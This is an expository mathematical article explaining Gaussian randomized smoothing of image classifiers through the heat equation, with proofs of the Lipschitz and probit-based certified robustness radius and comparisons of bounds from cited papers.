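# Gaussian smoothing of classifiers and the heat equation: what the link explains about adversarial robustness

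## What is a noise-averaged classifier, and what does the heat equation describe?

Gaussian smoothing makes a classifier, such as a neural network that labels photographs, harder to fool. The smoothed classifier adds different random noise, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), to each of many copies of its input, classifies every copy, and returns the most common class. Machine-learning researchers call this method randomized smoothing. They value it because it guarantees that, when one class wins the vote clearly, no change to the input within a certain distance, random or malicious, can alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

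As heat spreads through a body, it evens out temperature differences by the averaging behind this guarantee, with the same bell-shaped weights. The heat equation, which Joseph Fourier developed in 1822, describes this process.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes a list of d numbers and returns a class. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, so d is 150,528 and the photograph is a point in the d-dimensional space ℝ^d. Most classifiers first compute a score for each class. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018), the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the prediction is the class with the highest score.

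Neural networks are soft classifiers because they produce graded scores, such as 0.7 for "stop sign" and 0.2 for "yield sign". A hard classifier gives one class a score of 1 and every other class 0. We can turn any soft classifier into a hard one by keeping only the class with the highest score, but the course notes *Lecture 14* (2019) point out that this loses information, since top scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1.

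A hard classifier divides the space into decision regions, one for each class, which meet at the decision boundary. An attacker wants to push an input across that boundary with as small a change as possible. For an input x and a small change δ, x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier gives it a different class from x. On an image, δ can be too faint to see. Such changes take little computation to find, but Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that they rarely occur by chance unless they are large. Testing a classifier on randomly disturbed images therefore reveals little about its worst case.

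Whether a change δ is "small" depends on how we measure distance, and two measures are common. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate that when brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.0 can alter one pixel by all 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

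The two norms can give very different sizes for the same change. A shift of 8 levels in all 150,528 values of a photograph has an ℓ∞ size of about 0.03 but an ℓ2 length of about 12. This matters here because the guarantees from Gaussian noise are naturally about ℓ2 distance.

### Voting over noisy copies

An experiment by Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, gives the intuition for why noise can help against a carefully chosen change. They used a strong attack to make nine adversarial versions of an image of a handwritten 0, one for each wrong digit. They then drew 10,000 random points from a small cube around each version and ran them through the network. The network classified most of the points as 0, so taking the most common label around each version recovered the correct digit, even though the network misclassified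 the version itself.

Cohen and colleagues define the Gaussian version precisely. Start from any classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each coordinate of the input receives an independent draw from a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation σ. The noise level σ is the same for every input.

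We can also describe the smoothed classifier by its scores. Its score for a class is the base classifier's score for that class, averaged over the noise. A hard classifier gives a score of 1 to the noisy copies it assigns to the class and 0 to the rest, so the average is the probability of the class, as *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) notes. If the base classifier labels 81% of noisy copies of a stop sign "stop sign", the smoothed score for "stop sign" is 0.81.

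Nobody can compute this average exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues predict by running noisy copies of the input through the base classifier, counting the classes and applying a statistical test, and the procedure abstains if the leading class is not clearly ahead. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, and the procedure abstained on 12% of images. Using 10,000 copies reduced that to 1%.

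Guaranteeing a distance takes far more computation. Their procedure uses 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class, then 100,000 new ones to put a lower limit on its probability, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. The guarantee is statistical, because they allowed up to a 0.1% chance that the procedure would report a distance that does not hold.

Smoothing produces a second classifier, and the robustness guarantee applies only to that one. The base classifier still has whatever adversarial examples it had before.

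The other is the size of the noise. At σ = 0.25, the noise added to a 224-by-224 photograph has a typical ℓ2 length of σ√d, or about 97, while the attacks have lengths nearer 1. A base classifier that has seen only clean images may classify such noisy images poorly. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, added noise inside a network trained without it and averaged the results. Accuracy on small, unattacked photographs fell to about 20%, compared with the 92% that the same type of network normally reached. Averaging poor answers gives a poor result, so most users of the method train the base classifier on noisy images first.

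### The average as a convolution

Written as an integral, the smoothed score is

∫ F(y) · (2πσ²)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖x − y‖₂² / 2σ²) dy,

where F is the base classifier's score for the class. Mathematicians call this operation the convolution of F with a Gaussian. It is a weighted average of F over all points y, with the greatest weight at x itself and less and less weight further away.

Suppose the input is a single number, and F is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so the decision boundary is at zero. After averaging, the score at x is Φ(x/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below z. The score now rises gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1. It is 0.16 at a distance σ to the left of the boundary, 0.5 on the boundary, 0.84 at σ to the right and 0.98 at 2σ to the right.

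Smoothing a classifier averages its scores over neighbouring pictures, in a space where each point is a whole picture. Photo-editing software uses the same operation, called Gaussian blur, to average neighbouring pixels within one picture. Smoothing a classifier does not blur the pixels of any picture.

The Gaussian weight is greatest at x, but high-dimensional space has so much more volume further out that almost all of the "neighbouring" noisy copies land at a distance close to σ√d from x. The average is local in that σ sets its reach, but the images it covers do not look just like the original.

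### Heat in a rod

3Blue1Brown's *But what is a partial differential equation?* uses three neighbouring points to derive the rule for how temperature changes in a thin metal rod that is hot in some places and cold in others. If the points are at 20, 30 and 60 degrees, the outer two average 40, so the middle point warms up. The larger the gap between that average and the middle point's temperature, the faster it warms. If the points are at 20, 40 and 60 degrees, the middle point already matches its neighbours' average, so its temperature holds steady for the moment.

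The same gap can also be calculated from the temperature changes between neighboring points. In the first case, the temperature rises by 10 degrees over the first step and by 30 over the second. These rises differ by 20 degrees, twice the 10-degree gap between the middle point and the average around it. As the points move closer together, this difference divided by the square of their spacing approaches the second derivative. The second derivative therefore measures how a point compares with its immediate surroundings.

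In d dimensions a point has neighbours in every direction, and the matching quantity is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives over all coordinates:

Δu = ∂²u/∂x₁² + … + ∂²u/∂x_d².

For the bowl-shaped function u = x₁² + x₂² the Laplacian is 4. It is positive because every point on the bowl is lower than the average of the points around it. The heat equation sets the rate of change over time equal to this quantity:

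∂u/∂t = Δu.

A point warms when it is colder than the average around it, and cools when it is hotter.

The heat equation applies to a classifier if we treat the score for one class as a temperature. A hard classifier then corresponds to a body that starts at 1 degree throughout one decision region and at 0 everywhere else. The one-dimensional example above corresponds to a hot rod and a cold rod at the moment they touch. After time t, the temperature at position x is Φ(x/√(2t)), which is the ramp that the noise average produced, with √(2t) in place of σ.

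The match holds for every classifier and in any number of dimensions. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020) state as a theorem in *Adversarial Boot Camp* that the average over Gaussian noise, the convolution with a Gaussian and the solution of the heat equation are the same function. We can therefore write the smoothed score as u(x, t), where the diffusion time t = σ²/2 replaces the noise level σ. Doubling σ makes the diffusion time four times as long.

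### Slopes and Lipschitz bounds

To connect temperature to robustness, we need to measure how quickly a score can change as the input moves. The gradient ∇u is the list of first derivatives of u, one for each coordinate. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length is the slope in that direction. For u = 3x₁ + 4x₂, the gradient is (3, 4) and the steepest slope is 5.

A Lipschitz bound limits how steep a function can be anywhere. A function h is L-Lipschitz if |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of points. The smoothed ramp above satisfies this with L of about 0.4/σ, its slope at the boundary. No L works for the original jump or for any other hard classifier with more than one decision region.

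*Lecture 14* shows how such a bound rules out adversarial examples. Suppose the leading class scores 0.8, the runner-up scores 0.2, and every score is 0.5-Lipschitz. If the input moves by less than 0.6, each score changes by less than 0.3. The leading score then stays above 0.5 and all the others stay below 0.5, so the prediction cannot change. In general, if every score is L-Lipschitz, the prediction cannot change when the input moves by less than the gap between the top two scores divided by 2L.

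A useful L is hard to find. Brau and colleagues say that nearly every standard network has some Lipschitz constant, but its value after training is unknown, and multiplying the layers' constants usually gives an estimate that is far too high. Researchers can instead design the network's layers to limit L. *Lecture 14* said in 2019 that this typically did not work very well, while Brau and colleagues, writing seven years later, describe a gap that has narrowed. Gaussian averaging gives a bound that depends only on the noise level, whatever the underlying network.

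### From heuristic to guarantee

The first noise-based defences had no such bound. Cao and Gong's 2017 method took a majority vote over uniformly distributed noise. The results looked good until they tested an attacker who adapted to the method by doubling the size of the changes, which succeeded in up to 64% of attempts on handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise before every convolution layer, during both training and use, and summed the scores from about ten passes. Under a strong attack, their network kept 86% accuracy, compared with less than 10% for an unprotected one. However, this accuracy was measured against known attacks, and many defences with similar results later failed against stronger attacks.

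Lecuyer and colleagues supplied the first guarantee in February 2018. They based it on differential privacy, a theory of how to release statistics from a database without exposing any single record. If we treat the pixels of an image as the records, noise that hides a record also hides a small change to the pixels. That September, *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to prove larger safe distances.

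Cohen and colleagues then found the largest distance that can be guaranteed from the class probabilities alone. Their proof did not use differential privacy, so they renamed the method from PixelDP to "randomized smoothing". For 49% of a sample of ImageNet photographs, their smoothed classifier was correct and guaranteed to stay correct under any change of ℓ2 length below 0.5. No other method with guarantees had been shown to work on ImageNet.

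None of these three proofs used the heat equation. Campbell and colleagues explicitly used it in 2020 as the basis for a training method that imitates the noise average without sampling. Their method relies on the fact that noise-averaging is heat flow, which also raises the broader question of which facts about heat become facts about robustness.

Heat flow lowers peaks, fills in hollows, and immediately turns a sharp jump into a slope, which suggests limits on how abruptly a smoothed score can change. Very different starting temperatures also end up looking alike, so a smoothed classifier may reveal little about the fine detail of its base classifier. The heat equation contains no information about which label is correct. If the base classifier labels most noisy copies of a stop sign as yield signs, the smoothed classifier will also label the stop sign a yield sign, and its robustness guarantee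 will apply to that wrong label.

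## Why does averaging over Gaussian noise solve the heat equation?

Take one class, and let F(x) be the score between 0 and 1 that the base classifier gives it. Let Z be a standard Gaussian draw, with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The smoothed score at diffusion time t is

u(x, t) = E[F(x + √(2t) Z)],

where E means the average over all draws of Z. The noise level is σ = √(2t). At t = 0 there is no noise, so u(x, 0) = F(x). We want to show that ∂u/∂t = Δu at every later time. There are several short proofs, and three of them are worth going through because each makes different consequences easy to see.

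### Differentiating the bell curve

The average is an integral of F(y) against the Gaussian weight K(x − y, t), where

K(z, t) = (4πt)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖z‖₂² / 4t).

Speck (2011), in *The Fundamental Solution for the Heat Equation*, begins by checking that K itself solves the heat equation. Time appears in K twice, in the front factor and in the exponent, and differentiating both gives

∂K/∂t = (‖z‖₂²/4t² − d/2t) · K.

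Differentiating K twice in coordinate i multiplies it by zᵢ²/4t² − 1/2t. Summing these factors over all d coordinates gives the same bracket as before, so ∂K/∂t = ΔK.

In the integral for u, both x and t appear only inside K. Since F never exceeds 1 and K falls off very fast, we can move the derivatives inside the integral:

∂u/∂t − Δu = ∫ F(y) · (∂K/∂t − ΔK) dy = 0.

We never differentiated F, so it can jump from 0 to 1 any number of times. *Lecture 14* uses the same trick to find the gradient of a smoothed score, and assumes only that F is measurable, which is true of any classifier used in practice.

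The bracket is negative when ‖z‖₂ is below √(2td) = σ√d, the typical length of the noise, and positive when it is above. Increasing the noise slightly therefore moves weight from copies closer than that distance to copies further out. The score for "stop sign" rises if "stop sign" is more common among the copies that gain weight than among those that lose it.

### Adding up small steps

The calculation above confirms the equation without giving much sense of why second derivatives should appear. For that, take a smooth function g and add noise with a tiny variance h in each coordinate. A Taylor expansion gives

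g(x + √h Z) = g(x) + √h Σ Zᵢ ∂g/∂xᵢ + (h/2) Σ ZᵢZⱼ ∂²g/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ + …

Now average over Z. The first-derivative terms vanish because the noise goes uphill as often as downhill. The mixed terms vanish because the coordinates are independent. Only the terms with Zᵢ² survive, and Zᵢ² averages 1:

E[g(x + √h Z)] = g(x) + (h/2) Δg(x) + an error of order h².

A variance of h corresponds to a diffusion time of h/2, so the rate of change with respect to diffusion time is Δg. The bowl g = x₁² + x₂² has Laplacian 4, so the formula gives a rise of 4 · h/2 = 2h, which is exact in this case.

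Gaussian noise of variance σ² has the same distribution as the sum of n independent Gaussian draws, each of variance σ²/n, so we can reach a large noise level by adding many small draws. Each draw changes the score by the rule above, with an error of order σ⁴/n². The n errors together are of order σ⁴/n, which goes to zero as n grows. A hard classifier has no Taylor expansion at its decision boundary, but any small amount of noise makes its score smooth, and we can start the argument from that smoothed score.

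As the pieces become smaller, their running total becomes Brownian motion, the jittery path of a pollen grain in water. Campbell and colleagues credit Einstein with linking Brownian motion to the heat equation. For a classifier, many such paths start at the input x and move randomly through the space of possible images. The smoothed score is the average of the base classifier's scores at their endpoints.

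### Damping ripples

Suppose the score is a ripple, cos(ω·x), which varies in the direction of ω with wavelength 2π/‖ω‖₂. The ripple is in how the score changes as the input x changes, not in stripes within a picture.

Adding noise ε turns the ripple into

cos(ω·x + ω·ε) = cos(ω·x) cos(ω·ε) − sin(ω·x) sin(ω·ε).

The sine term averages to zero by symmetry. The average of cos(ω·ε) is exp(−σ²‖ω‖₂²/2), a standard fact about Gaussians. So averaging returns the same ripple with a smaller amplitude.

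The heat equation also shrinks each ripple. The Laplacian of a ripple is −‖ω‖₂² times the ripple, so its amplitude decays as exp(−‖ω‖₂² t). This factor equals the one from Gaussian averaging when t = σ²/2. Each ripple decays independently, so any score we can build from ripples also follows the heat equation.

Vázquez (2017), in *Asymptotic behaviour methods for the Heat Equation*, runs this calculation in the opposite direction. He starts with all the heat at a single point, a distribution that contains ripples of every frequency in equal strength. Damping each ripple and then adding them up produces the Gaussian.

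The damping depends very strongly on wavelength:

| Wavelength of the ripple | Amplitude left at σ = 0.25 | Amplitude left at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | less than 0.000001% |
| 1 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 73% | 29% |
| 4 | 93% | 73% |

Only the ratio of wavelength to noise level matters, so the same percentages appear in both columns. At a wavelength of 0.5, an attacker can get from a crest to a trough by moving the input only 0.25. Noise with σ = 0.25 almost flattens that ripple but barely changes one whose crests and troughs are 2 apart.

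### Diffusion time and noise level

Papers on smoothing write the equation in different ways, and it is easy to lose a factor of 2 when moving between them. These three versions give the same smoothed score:

| Equation | Run it until | Stopping time for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ∂u/∂t = Δu | t = σ²/2 | 0.125 |
| ∂u/∂s = (σ²/2) Δu | s = 1 | 1 |
| ∂u/∂v = ½ Δu | v = σ² | 0.25 |

In the first version, heat always spreads at the same speed, so more noise means a longer time. The second fixes the time at 1 and makes heat spread faster when there is more noise. In the third, the time equals the variance. Speck's notes cover all three by writing the equation as ∂u/∂t = DΔu, where D is the diffusivity of the material. Only the product of D and the time matters, and it must equal σ²/2.

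Campbell and colleagues use the second version, as do Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023) in *An axiomatized PDE model of deep neural networks*. Wang and colleagues derive the term ½σ²Δu for randomized smoothing, but their summary table lists it as σ²Δu. If the equation were run to time 1 with the table's term, the standard deviation of the noise would be about 41% larger than σ.

### A flat decision boundary

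For a linear classifier, we can write the smoothed score as a formula. Suppose its class occupies the half-space where x₁ > 0, so the decision boundary is flat. The noise in the other coordinates never moves a copy across the boundary, and the problem reduces to the one-dimensional ramp:

u(x, t) = Φ(x₁/√(2t)) = Φ(x₁/σ).

We can check this directly. Let s = x₁/√(2t), and let φ be the standard bell curve, the derivative of Φ. The time derivative of u is −sφ(s)/(2t), and its second derivative in x₁ is φ′(s)/(2t). These are equal because φ′(s) = −sφ(s).

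An input at distance 0.5 inside the boundary has a smoothed score of 0.98 at σ = 0.25, 0.84 at σ = 0.5 and 0.69 at σ = 1. For any other flat boundary, we replace x₁ with the signed distance to it, which is negative on the far side.

The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions. At σ = 0.25, if a photograph is 0.25 from a flat boundary, 84% of its noisy copies keep its label, even though the noise is hundreds of times longer than that distance. Nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary and does not affect the label.

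### Is this the only solution?

The proofs so far show that the Gaussian average is a solution with the right starting values, but it is not the only one. Tychonov found a solution that is zero everywhere at the start and nonzero later. This is possible because the solution grows extremely fast with distance from the origin.

University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The Heat Equation* proves that only one continuous solution with given starting values can stay below C·exp(a‖x‖₂²) for some constants C and a. The proof considers the difference w between two such solutions with the same starting values, so w starts at zero. It subtracts from w tiny multiples of t and of a positive solution that grows even faster far from the origin. The result is negative far from the origin, so if it were positive anywhere, it would have a highest point at some place and time. There, its second derivatives could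 not be positive and its time derivative could not be negative. But subtracting the multiple of t makes the time derivative strictly smaller than the Laplacian, which is a contradiction, so the result is never positive. Letting the tiny multiples shrink to zero shows that w is never positive either. Swapping the two solutions shows that w is never negative, so they are the same.

Scores between 0 and 1 are well within the limit. For a continuous base score, the Gaussian average is therefore the only bounded solution.

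A hard classifier's base score F is discontinuous, but the smoothed score u is continuous at every t > 0, so u cannot converge to F uniformly as t goes to zero. Robinson and Rodríguez-Bernal (2018), in *Optimal existence classes and nonlinear–like dynamics in the linear heat equation*, prove that the average gap between u and F over any bounded region still shrinks to zero. Their uniqueness theorem also applies when u approaches its starting values in this averaged sense, so the heat equation has only one bounded solution with a hard classifier as its starting temperature.

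As the noise shrinks to zero, u approaches the base score of 0 or 1 at any input inside a decision region. On a flat boundary it approaches 0.5, regardless of which class the base classifier assigns to the boundary. Changing the labels on a set of zero volume does not change u, so a single misclassified point surrounded by correctly classified ones has no effect on the smoothed score.

### What every smoothed score has in common

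For any t > 0, the smoothed score has derivatives of every order, however irregular the base classifier is. Heat also spreads at infinite speed in the heat equation, so if the base classifier assigns even a small region of input space to a class, that class's smoothed score is positive everywhere. But at a distance of 10σ from a half-space assigned to a class, that class's score is only about 10⁻²³, so almost certainly none of 100,000 noisy copies would be assigned to it.

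By the maximum principle, a solution never rises above its highest starting value or falls below its lowest. This is obvious for an average, and it also follows locally from the equation. At a peak, no second derivative is positive, so Δu is not positive and the peak cannot rise. As a result, smoothed scores stay between 0 and 1, and if the base scores add up to 1 across the classes, so do the smoothed ones. Enlarging a class's decision region cannot lower its smoothed score anywhere. If two base classifiers' scores never differ by more than 0.1, neither do their smoothed scores.

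Let P_t be the operation that turns a starting function into its heat-equation solution at time t. Running the equation for time s and then for time t is the same as running it for time s + t, so P_t P_s = P_(s+t). Mathematicians call a family of operations with this property a semigroup. For Gaussian noise, the property means that variances add. Smoothing the scores at σ = 0.3 and then smoothing the result at σ = 0.4 is the same as smoothing once at σ = 0.5, because 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 = 0.5².

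This works only if we keep the scores between the two smoothings. Suppose the base classifier has a flat boundary, and we reduce the scores to hard labels after the first smoothing. These labels match the original ones, so the second smoothing, at σ = 0.4, gives an input 0.5 inside the boundary a score of Φ(0.5/0.4), or 0.89. A single smoothing at σ = 0.5 would have given it 0.84.

### Running the equation backward

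In principle, we could recover the base classifier from the smoothed scores, up to sets of zero volume, because the damping factor exp(−σ²‖ω‖₂²/2) is never zero and so no ripple disappears completely.

In practice the calculation cannot recover fine detail, because undoing the damping means multiplying each ripple, along with any error in the smoothed scores, by exp(+σ²‖ω‖₂²/2). At σ = 0.25 this factor is about 139 for a wavelength of 0.5, and about 370 million for a wavelength of 0.25. Estimating a score from 100,000 noisy copies leaves a typical error of up to 0.0016. A ripple of wavelength 0.25 that swings between 0 and 1 in the base score has an amplitude of only about 0.000000001 after smoothing, which is far smaller than the sampling error.

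An example in Brigham Young University's notes on inverse problems shows that no level of error is safe when the heat equation is run backward. The example uses a rod of length L with both ends held at zero and starts from a ripple of height 1/n with n half-waves. After time t, the ripple's height is (1/n)·exp((nπ/L)² t). For L = 1 and t = 0.01, a ripple with 10 half-waves grows from 0.1 to about 1,900, and one with 20 half-waves grows from 0.05 to about 7 × 10¹⁵. A large enough n makes the starting ripple as small as we like and the later one as large as we like.

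### Scores obey the equation, labels do not

Each class's score solves the heat equation, but the predicted label does not, because choosing the highest score is not an averaging operation. As the noise grows, the scores at an input change smoothly, while the label changes only when a different class's score becomes the highest. The difference between the scores of two fixed classes is also a solution, because the heat equation is linear. The gap between the leading class and the runner-up generally is not, because the runner-up can be a different class at different inputs.

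We also have to decide which score to average. A neural network first produces unrestricted numbers, called logits, and then usually converts them into probabilities. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats this conversion as a choice. One common choice, hardmax, turns the network into a hard classifier, so averaging its scores is the same as counting votes, as Cohen and colleagues do. We could also average the probabilities or the logits. Each average solves the heat equation from a different starting function, and they can give different labels.

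The winning class can depend on whether we average votes, probabilities or logits. Suppose a classifier choosing between classes A and B gives A a probability of 0.6 on 60% of the noisy copies and 0.1 on the other 40%. A wins the vote, but its average probability is 0.4, so B wins if we average probabilities. Now suppose A's logit is 1 below B's on 90% of the copies and 20 above it on the other 10%. A loses the vote, and its average probability is 0.34, but its logit is on average 1.1 higher than B's, so A wins if we average logits.

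In the second case, a tenth of the copies determine the outcome because their logits are so extreme. A score between 0 and 1 limits how much any group of copies can affect the average, and guarantees for smoothed classifiers depend on that limit. Averaged logits still solve the heat equation as long as the logits do not grow too fast with distance, but the maximum principle no longer keeps the averages between 0 and 1.

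The order of operations also matters when attacking a smoothed classifier. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) search for a small change to the input that maximizes −log u, where u is the smoothed score of the correct class. Cohen and colleagues had suggested maximizing the average of −log F instead, which takes the logarithm before the average. Salman and colleagues point out that this solves a different problem, finding a change that fools the base classifier even under noise, and that Cohen and colleagues had found such attacks ineffective.

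Averaging −log F over Gaussian noise gives a solution of the heat equation that starts from −log F, provided the average is finite. Averaging F first to get u and then taking the logarithm introduces an extra term, so w = −log u satisfies ∂w/∂t = Δw − ‖∇w‖₂².

### Why the noise has to be Gaussian

Much of the small-step argument would also work with other noise. A small amount of noise changes a smooth score g by about (h/2)Δg if the noise averages to zero, has variance h in every coordinate, is uncorrelated between coordinates and rarely takes very large values. Larger amounts are harder to handle because adding independent draws of other noise can change the shape of its distribution. The sum of two independent Gaussian draws is also Gaussian, but the sum of two independent draws from the same uniform distribution has a triangular distribution.

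Uniform noise on a line shows what goes wrong. Let u(x, a) be the average of F between x − a and x + a. Differentiating with respect to a gives

∂u/∂a = (1/a) · [½F(x + a) + ½F(x − a) − u(x, a)].

The rate of change of the score at x depends on the base classifier's scores at a distance a on either side. The heat equation, by contrast, needs only the current smoothed score immediately around x. Cauchy noise, which has a bell-shaped distribution with much heavier tails than Gaussian noise, adds up to more Cauchy noise, but even a small amount of it includes occasional huge jumps, so the rate of change at x depends on scores far away.

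Computer vision researchers reached a similar conclusion while studying how to blur images. Lindeberg recounts Koenderink's proof that if blurring creates no new detail and works the same way at every place and in every direction, the blurred versions of a two-dimensional image must satisfy the diffusion equation, another name for the heat equation. In a later account, Lindeberg (1997) explains that the semigroup property and continuity are enough to guarantee that some fixed rule gives the rate of change. That rule need not be local.

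Wang and colleagues prove a related result for classifiers. They consider operations that turn a simple classifier into a more complicated one over time, and assume that the operations are linear, preserve order (a score that is higher everywhere stays higher), and can continue from any intermediate stage. They also assume locality, meaning that two scores with the same derivatives of every order at a point start changing there at the same rate, along with some regularity conditions. The only equation that fits has the form

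∂u/∂t = v·∇u + Σ σᵢⱼ ∂²u/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

The first term moves scores from place to place, and the second spreads them out. If we require the same rule at every point and in every direction, the first term must vanish, because a nonzero v would single out a direction, and the second must be a multiple of the Laplacian. This gives the heat equation, whose only bounded solution is the Gaussian average. Other noise distributions also define smoothed classifiers, and some come with guarantees, but these need a different derivation.

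## How does the heat equation yield a guaranteed robustness radius?

Suppose a smoothed classifier with two classes gives a photograph a score of 0.99 for "stop sign". To change the answer, an attacker must lower that score to 0.5. The required change in the input depends on how steeply the score can fall, and heat flow limits the steepness of any score that lies between 0 and 1 before smoothing.

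### The steepest possible slope

Differentiating the Gaussian weight in the smoothed score gives the slope in the direction of any unit vector e:

e·∇u(x) = (1/σ) · E[F(x + σZ) · (Z·e)].

Here Z·e is the part of the noise that points along e, and it is a standard normal draw. Since F lies between 0 and 1, the average is largest when F is 1 wherever Z·e is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. The average is then 1/√(2π), so

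‖∇u‖₂ ≤ 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/σ.

A classifier with a flat boundary through x reaches this limit, so no smaller constant would be correct for every classifier. Salman and colleagues prove a weaker version as their first lemma, with a constant of √(2/π) for σ = 1, twice the constant here. Their proof uses only |F| ≤ 1, which would also allow scores of −1, so it counts both halves of the normal distribution.

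At σ = 0.5, the steepest slope is about 0.80. To lower the score from 0.99 to 0.50, the attacker must move the input by at least 0.49/0.80, or 0.61. With the constant from the lemma, the guaranteed distance would be 0.31.

This method can never guarantee a radius much larger than that. Even a perfect score of 1 can fall by only 0.5 before it reaches 0.5, which gives a radius of 0.63. The calculation assumes that the score falls at the maximum rate throughout, but a score near 1 cannot change that fast, because it would soon exceed 1 in the opposite direction. For a flat boundary, the slope where the score is 0.99 is only 0.053, a fifteenth of the slope at the boundary.

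### Measuring scores in standard deviations

We need a scale on which the flat boundary has the same slope everywhere. The probit Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, provides one. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes 1 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. Let

v(x, t) = Φ⁻¹(u(x, t)).

For a flat boundary, u = Φ(x₁/σ), so v = x₁/σ. This is a straight line with slope 1/σ. For any other classifier, σv is the distance at which a flat boundary would produce the same score. We can now state the sharp bound, which is that for every base classifier

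‖∇v‖₂ ≤ 1/σ.

Moving the input by a distance r changes σv by at most r. Salman and colleagues prove this in their second lemma without using the heat equation.

### Deriving the bound from the heat equation

We start by finding the equation that v satisfies. Since u = Φ(v), the chain rule gives ∂u/∂t = φ(v) ∂v/∂t and ∇u = φ(v)∇v, where φ is the standard bell curve. Taking second derivatives and using φ′(v) = −vφ(v) gives

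Δu = φ(v) · (Δv − v‖∇v‖₂²).

The heat equation sets ∂u/∂t equal to Δu. Dividing both sides by φ(v), which is never zero, leaves

∂v/∂t = Δv − v‖∇v‖₂².

The quantity we want to limit is the squared slope w = ‖∇v‖₂². Its time derivative is 2∇v·∇(∂v/∂t). Substituting the equation for v gives

∂w/∂t = 2∇v·∇(Δv) − 2v∇v·∇w − 2w².

The first term on the right is related to the Laplacian of w. Differentiating w twice with the product rule gives Δw = 2|D²v|² + 2∇v·∇(Δv), where |D²v|² is the sum of the squares of all the second derivatives of v. Geometers call this Bochner's identity, and in curved space it has an extra term. Using it to replace the first term, we get

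∂w/∂t = Δw − 2|D²v|² − 2v∇v·∇w − 2w².

Now look at the point where w is largest. There ∇w is zero, Δw is not positive, and −2|D²v|² is never positive anywhere. So the largest value of w falls at least as fast as a quantity y that obeys

dy/dt = −2y².

The solution is y = 1/(2t + 1/M), where M is the starting value. However large M is, y is below 1/(2t) at every later time. Since σ² = 2t, this gives the bound we wanted, w ≤ 1/σ².

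The slope shrinks mainly because of the last term in the equation for w. Where v is steep, w² is large and the slope shrinks quickly, so even a slope that starts out infinite is finite after any positive time. A hard classifier starts with an infinite slope because it jumps at its decision boundary.

### What the argument assumes

The derivation above has three gaps. The probit is infinite at scores of 0 and 1, the starting slope of a hard classifier is infinite, and in unbounded space w might approach its largest value without reaching it. We can close all three by changing the base score slightly.

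We first replace F by ε + (1 − 2ε)F for a small ε, so that every score lies between ε and 1 − ε. We then run the heat equation for a short time s and use the result as the new starting score. This new score has bounded derivatives of every order, so v and w stay bounded from then on, and M is finite.

The difference z = w − y then satisfies

∂z/∂t ≤ Δz − 2v∇v·∇z − 2(w + y)z,

and z is not positive at the start. If z became positive and had a highest point, the last term would push it down there. To make sure that a highest point exists, we subtract a tiny multiple of a function that grows with distance, as in the proof that the heat equation has only one bounded solution. It follows that z never becomes positive.

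Finally, as s and ε shrink to zero, the smoothed score and its gradient at any fixed t > 0 approach those obtained by smoothing the original F, so the bound holds there too. The bound therefore requires only that F is measurable and lies between 0 and 1. The exception is a class that fills all of space or none of it, up to a set of zero volume. Its smoothed score stays at 1 everywhere or 0 everywhere.

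### From slope to radius

Let p_A be the smoothed score of the leading class at x, and p_B that of the runner-up. If the input moves by δ, the probit of the leading score falls by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ, and the probit of any other score rises by at most the same amount. The leading class stays ahead as long as

Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ.

Solving for ‖δ‖₂ gives the certified radius, the distance within which no change can alter the prediction:

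R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16, nearly twice the 0.61 we got from the constant slope.

A third bound is based on variance. Bakry, Baudoin and colleagues (2018), in *On gradient bounds for the heat kernel on the Heisenberg group*, discuss the reverse Poincaré inequality, which in ordinary flat space is

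2t‖∇P_t F‖₂² ≤ P_t(F²) − (P_t F)².

The right-hand side is the variance of the base score over the noise. For a hard classifier, this variance equals u(1 − u), so the slope is at most √(u(1 − u))/σ. With two classes, this bound guarantees a radius of σ·arcsin(2p_A − 1). The table compares the three radii at σ = 0.5.

| Leading score p_A | Constant slope | Variance | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
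| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
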